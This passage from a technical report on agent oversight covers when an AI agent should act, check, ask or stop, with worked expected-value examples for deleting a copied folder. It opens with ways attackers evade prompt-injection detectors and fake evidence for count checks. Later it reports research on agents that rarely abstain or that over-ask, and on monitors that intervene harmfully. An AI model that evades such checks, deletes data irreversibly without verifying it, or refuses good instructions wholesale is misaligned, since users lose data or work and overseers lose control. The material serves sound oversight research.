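The detector also relies heavily on finding the attacker's exact words in the agent's tool call. Removing those words from the text the detector could read made one version do worse than chance. Recalibrating kept violations under the limit, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless arguments, which left the agent able to do little useful work.

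Contracts have the same weakness if the attacker controls the evidence. Dip and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about their count check can make a service return false numbers that add up correctly. Checksums prove nothing if the attacker has replaced the program that computes them. The check has to use a source that the attacker cannot alter.

A stricter defence is a fixed rule that untrusted text may never determine a recipient, credential or command. The rule does not depend on how often attacks occur, but it blocks legitimate requests, such as paying an invoice to the account number printed on it.

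### When the human answers wrongly

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always picks the right option if it is in the set, and halts the robot if it is not. If people made a mistake in 10% of the trials in which the robot asks for help, then at a help rate of 92% the risk of failure could rise by as much as 9.2 percentage points, and a guaranteed success rate of 75% would fall to about 66%. Ren and colleagues leave modelling such mistakes to future work.

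The person may also lack the relevant information. A user asked "The copy succeeded. Delete the original?" knows whether they want the folder deleted, but not whether all 40 files reached the other disk. If they say yes, they have confirmed only what they want, so the agent still has to compare the folders.

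## Choosing to act, check, ask or stop

KnowNo's robot asks for help whenever more than one option passes its threshold, even if a mistake would do little harm. A rule that also weighs the consequences of each choice lets an agent decide whether to act, look for more evidence, ask someone or leave the task alone.

### The confidence each action needs

The coding agent has copied a folder and is about to delete the original. Suppose that a correct deletion is worth 10, a wrong one costs 1,000 and stopping is worth 0. The agent can also check the copy first, at a cost of 1. Unlike the perfect check in the earlier example, this one catches 90% of incomplete copies, though it never rejects a complete one. If p is the probability that the copy is complete, the expected values are

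delete at once: 10p − 1,000(1 − p)

check, and delete if the copy passes: 10p − 100(1 − p) − 1

stop: 0

The penalty of 1,000 becomes 100 in the second line because only one incomplete copy in ten passes the check. At 97% confidence, deleting immediately has an expected value of −20.3, while checking first has an expected value of 5.7, so the agent should check.

Now suppose the agent can undo a wrong deletion, which makes that outcome worth −5. At the same 97% confidence, deleting at once is worth 9.55 and checking first is worth 8.69, so the agent should delete without checking. The table gives the best choice at every level of confidence.

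| Best choice | Wrong deletion costs 1,000 | Wrong deletion costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Below 91.8% | Below 14.3% |
| Check first | 91.8% to 99.9% | 14.3% to 77.8% |
| Delete at once | Above 99.9% | Above 77.8% |

The confidence an agent needs therefore depends on the action, and a single threshold will be wrong for most of what it does. With a threshold of 95%, the agent would delete the only full version at 96% confidence, even though the expected value is −30.4. It would also refuse a reversible deletion at 90% confidence, even though the expected value is 8.5.

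An undo only helps if someone notices the mistake in time. If people notice half of the wrong deletions in time, the average loss from a wrong deletion is 502.5. Deleting at once is then worth −5.4 when the agent is 97% confident, and checking is best again. Deleting at once would stay the best choice only if people noticed about 97% of the mistakes in time.

The rule also depends on an accurate p. The overconfident agent described earlier, which reports 99.95% when only 98% of copies are complete, would delete at once. At the true rate of 98%, deleting at once has an expected value of −10.2, while checking first has an expected value of 6.8. An unnecessary check lowers the expected value by at most 1. Since most measures of an agent's confidence are unreliable, it is safer to check before every irreversible deletion than to let the agent calculate whether a check is needed.

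### What information is worth

The value of a piece of information is how much it raises the expected value of the agent's best plan. At 97% confidence, the best plan without a check is to stop, which is worth 0. With a check that had no drawbacks, the agent could expect 6.7, so it should check if the drawbacks lower the expected value by less than 6.7.

A check has no value if no result would change the agent's decision. At 50% confidence that the copy is complete, the agent is most uncertain, but the check is worthless because a pass would raise its confidence to only 90.9%, and deleting without further checks requires 99.0%. The check is most valuable, at about 8.9, when the agent is 99.0% confident, because deleting and stopping are then equally good. At 99.99% confidence, its value falls to 0.09.

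An agent can also gain information by asking the user a question. Lin and colleagues describe a method in which the agent picks the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if this information gain outweighs the disruption to the user. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* trains agents by rewarding them for asking such questions.

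Information gain measures how much an answer would reveal, which can differ from how useful the answer would be. Suppose the agent doesn't know which of eight names to give a log file or which of two folders to delete, and the options in each case are equally likely. Learning the right name would provide three bits of information, and learning the right folder would provide only one. But misnaming a log file does much less harm than deleting the wrong folder, so asking about the folder has the higher value of information.

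### Moving in order to see

Robots can also act to gain information. In 1960 the control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term dual control for problems in which an action both steers a system and affects how much the controller learns about it. Suppose a robot is unsure how well its brakes work on a wet floor. If it drives straight towards the shelf, it learns nothing about the brakes until it needs them. It could instead tap them while it is still 3 m away, losing a little time but allowing it to choose a safe point to start braking. A certainty-equivalent planner has no reason to tap the brakes, because it treats its estimate of their strength as exact.

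Belief-space planning approximates the exact solution of a POMDP, which includes information-gathering tests whenever they improve the expected outcome. The planner chooses a path and predicts how the robot's belief will change along it. Suppose the robot's position estimate has a standard deviation of 0.10 m and the chance of collision is limited to 1% on each side. The robot then needs 0.23 m of clearance on each side and can't use a doorway that leaves 0.15 m. If it first drives past a landmark that reduces the standard deviation to 0.05 m, it needs only 0.12 m and can go through.

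According to Vahs and colleagues, the early versions assumed normal distributions. Later versions represent a belief with many sample states, so they can handle a robot that might be on either of two floors. They also search for actions that would rule out one of the floors.

Vahs and colleagues also warn that a robot can get stuck if it always takes the action that most reduces uncertainty at the next step. If the nearest wall is ten steps away, no single step gives the robot any information. Their controller learns a score that measures how far the belief is from being certain enough, taking later steps into account. If there is always an action that lowers the score by at least η on average until it reaches zero, the expected number of steps is at most the starting score divided by η, rounded up. With a starting score of 10 and an η of 0.5, the bound is 20 steps.

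A coding agent may need to plan ahead in the same way. It learns nothing about the copy by connecting the other disk, but it has to connect the disk before it can list the files.

### Equal risk, different remedies

The folder rule depends only on confidence because the downsides of each option and the accuracy of the check are fixed. These usually change during a long run. Suppose a copy has stopped halfway in each of two runs, and both runs are 80% likely to fail. The original folder still exists in the first run, but the agent has already deleted it in the second. A person who steps in can rescue the first run but perhaps not the second.

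Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, therefore argue that an overseer should estimate how much each intervention would help. The intervention advantage of option i at a given point in a run is

Aᵢ = expected utility if the overseer chooses i − expected utility if the agent continues

Intervening is better than continuing whenever Aᵢ is positive, provided the utility includes the downsides of intervening. Lin and colleagues show that a threshold on risk gives the same decisions in the special case where the only alternative to continuing has a fixed utility.

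To measure the advantage, Zhang and colleagues restored simulated household tasks from ALFWorld to the same point several times. From there, they tried letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, and quitting, and recorded each result. Where a learned score for the risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best at 46% of the points and quitting was best at 48%. The two kinds of point were mixed together across the range of scores, so no threshold could separate them. Better calibration doesn't help, because it changes the scores without changing their order. Recalibrating one confidence score cut its error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions.

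They then trained controllers that differed mainly in what they predicted. Regret is the average difference in utility between the best option and the chosen one.

| What the controller predicts | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail | 0.513 |
| The value of letting the agent continue | 0.451 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
| The value of handing over | 0.094 |
| The values of continuing and of handing over | 0.069 |

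These figures assume an ideal expert, which makes handing over tasks unusually valuable. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert, the controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of the tasks, and 45% succeeded. A controller triggered by the risk of failure handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions. The original agents were small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

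### Interventions that do harm

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also derail one that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the trade-off with three rates. Let f be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that it rescues, and d the share of successes that it derails. The success rate then changes by

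f·r − (1 − f)·d

so intervening helps only if f is greater than d/(r + d).

In one test, a small critic model predicted failures very well, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted one, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the log. On HotpotQA, these interventions cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while GLM-4.7's fell by at most four points.

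Intervention helped slightly when the agent usually failed. In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Interventions rescued about 12% of the failures and derailed about 56% of the successes, which puts the threshold at 82%. Because the failure rate was above that threshold, the formula predicted a gain, and in the full test the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. An operator could run a similar pilot before turning on an automatic critic, although the estimate of d, the share of successes derailed, will be rough when few runs succeed.

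In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) examined when help is useful during a run. They took 1,864 runs, offered four kinds of help at every step before the last, and let the agent finish each time, producing about 82,000 continuations. The help was a prompt to reflect, a critic's feedback, an action written by a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps scored from 0 to 1, help at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other.

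On AppWorld, measures of uncertainty identified failing runs moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but were poor at identifying the step where advice would help most. For advice based on past failures, the best measure's ranking of the steps had a median correlation of only 0.15 with how much the advice helped. That measure, the probability the model assigned to its own step being correct, was among the worst at detecting failing runs.

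Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the recorded results of helping and limited how many successful runs it could disturb. The monitor raised scores in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average, and beat the best of five earlier methods in 11 of the 12.

### Before the irreversible step

Many mistakes need no intervention. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors that agents made in recorded runs on computers and websites. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. One agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake at the next step and soon returned to the airline's site. Waiting is sensible after a mistake like that because the mistake does no lasting harm.

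An overseer can sometimes wait until a run is over before acting on the agent's confidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares two methods that use an agent's stated confidence. The first pauses the agent to reflect whenever its confidence drops during the run, and the second lets it finish and restarts the task if its final confidence is low. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three benchmarks. The comparison may overstate the benefit of restarting, because the pausing method is fairly weak. In tests by Li and colleagues, pausing changed the success rate on AppWorld by less than one percentage point.

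Restarting also requires that the first attempt had no lasting effects. An agent can reopen a file, but it can't unsend an email to the wrong person. Lin and colleagues note that handing over is most valuable before an irreversible action, and that its value may fall as side effects build up. Waiting gives more evidence about whether the agent needs help, but it is useful only until that action. In the folder example, the agent has to check after copying, when there is something to compare, and before deleting. An hour later, the same check could only confirm the loss.

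### Having a signal and using it

An agent can have evidence of a problem and still act as if nothing were wrong. SilentGuard's warnings, for example, lowered open models' confidence in a count but rarely stopped them from reporting it.

*CALVERT* (Vinod, Ding and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) tested whether agents make better choices if they can see calibrated scores. The agents answer questions by searching for evidence. At each turn, the prompt contains two scores for the model's confidence in its current answer and two for how well the evidence supports that answer. The prompt sets no thresholds, so the agent decides how to use the scores when choosing whether to accept the answer, search again, rewrite the answer or split the question into parts.

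The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B on 300 questions from each set. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| Questions | F1 without scores | F1 with scores | Change in turns per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 71.1 | 72.5 | −1.26 |
| 2Wiki | 66.0 | 69.7 | −1.87 |
| MuSiQue | 42.6 | 42.4 | −0.64 |
| WiTQA | 82.2 | 86.9 | +0.25 |

On the first three sets, which need several facts per question, the agent had been searching more than necessary. On WiTQA, where one fact is enough, it had relied too much on memory, and the scores led it to search more often. Results were less consistent for a second model, Mistral-24B, whose F1 rose on three sets but fell by 2.7 on HotpotQA.

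A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did worse with the scores than without them until it was trained to use them. After reinforcement learning with the scores, it reached an F1 of 45.6 on 200 HotpotQA questions, compared with 39.7 after the same training without them.

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, found that models that plan for robots seldom decline an instruction or ask for clarification. They wrote 6,069 instructions for photographs of real scenes, all of them unfit to carry out as given. Some asked for an object that wasn't there, and others said to move "the wooden block" when there were several. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked in 39.0% of cases, and the specialised robot planner Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 did so in 16.5%. Across six models, the rate was 41.3% for missing objects but only 2.6% for ambiguous references. Within the GPT-5.4 family,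 larger models did no better, and more reasoning made the results worse.

Changing the prompt had a much greater effect. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, telling the robot planner that it could abstain and giving it examples raised its abstention rate from 18.2% to 93.6%. That suggests the model could already recognise most of these problems but made a plan anyway. However, every instruction in the test called for abstention, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The results don't show how often the new prompt would make the planner refuse good instructions.

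The test also doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. A robot that moves the wrong block can usually put it back, so guessing may be better than asking. Yeke and colleagues also count a plan to search for a missing object as a failure to abstain, although searching is often a reasonable way to gather information.

### Asking or assuming

Programmers often leave out details that a coding agent needs. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, with incomplete instructions. In their system, one agent looks for missing information and decides when to ask, while another writes the code. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on a blog about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gives more of their figures. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the results were:

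| Instructions and method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Incomplete, no questions | 54.8% |
| Incomplete, one agent that can ask | 61.2% |
| Incomplete, separate agent decides when to ask | 69.4% |
| Complete | 70.4% |

The two-agent system asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks. On the others, it solved 76.9%, about the same as the 77.6% solved by the agent that couldn't ask. So the extra agent didn't help by itself, and the gain probably came from the answers to its questions.

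The system asked about 210 questions per 100 tasks, averaging 3.06 on the tasks where it asked any. It solved 14.6 more tasks per 100 than the agent that couldn't ask, or one extra task for about every 14 questions. If each question takes the user a minute, that is about 14 minutes per extra task solved, which is worthwhile if the task would take an hour by hand but not if it would take five minutes. With the model Kimi K2.6, the system asked about 760 questions per 100 tasks and solved the same share, 69.4%.

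The two-agent system also asked its questions earlier. It asked 85% of them in the early and middle stages, while the single agent using Claude asked 43.9% of its questions late in the run, when it may already have written code based on a wrong guess.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including the one from *Ask or Assume?*, often miss necessary questions. Its own method searches widely for possible questions and then removes the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, this method best balanced missed and unnecessary questions with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

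Doubt is a reason to ask only if the other person is likely to do better. Under Lin and colleagues' rule, the agent hands over a decision only when its own expected loss exceeds the other person's expected loss plus the loss from asking. If the agent is right about a technical setting 70% of the time and the user 60% of the time, asking makes the result worse as well as slower. It also helps to know whether the user can settle the doubt, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent report its doubt about the request separately from its doubt about the next action.

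Asking too many questions can also make the answers less reliable. Suppose the agent has verified the copy and is 97% sure that the user meant this folder. If a question carries a penalty of 2 and the user always answers correctly, asking is worth 7.7. But a user who has approved dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them. If the user approves 80% of wrong deletions, asking is worth −16.3, which is worse than stopping. Asking is better than stopping only if the user catches more than about three-quarters of the mistakes.

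Robots can also ask too many questions, a tendency found in two earlier studies of clarifying questions that *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) cites. Sometimes an agent can reason about its assumptions instead of asking. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) takes the assumptions in a language model's reasoning, such as where an object might be or what a teammate intends, and arranges them in a decision tree. On two tests of teamwork in simulated homes, agents that used the tree did better than agents that relied on frequent messages.

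### Permissions, sandboxes, dry runs and undo

Operators can also restrict an agent without measuring its confidence, most simply by requiring approval for certain types of action. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, Codex has a mode in which the user approves every step, and more automatic modes for editing files and for running without interruption. It also has a planning mode, in which the agent gathers context and proposes a plan before writing code.

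Lin and colleagues argue that coarse permissions can limit the worst harm when confidence estimates are inaccurate. If every deletion needs approval, even an overconfident agent has to ask before deleting a file. But an action's type is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. Deleting a temporary file is harmless, while a command that moves files can destroy them, as appears to have happened to the Gemini CLI user. A script that runs before each tool call can be more precise, because it can compare the two folders without interrupting the user.

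A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. It caps the damage from any mistake, but it can also block the check, as may have happened to the Gemini agent. A sandbox should therefore let an agent read any location that it can write to.

A dry run lists what a command would do without carrying it out. Before a deletion, it would show the user that the agent had picked the wrong folder, but not that the copy was incomplete, because the list covers only the files to be deleted.

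Undo changes the decision most, since it reduces the loss from 1,000 to 5 if the agent makes a mistake, but it has to cover the action. An undo feature that records only changes from the agent's own file editor can't restore a folder deleted with a shell command. Moving the folder to the recycle bin avoids this problem but doesn't free any disk space until someone empties the bin, so an agent that is deleting the folder because the disk is full still has to check the copy.
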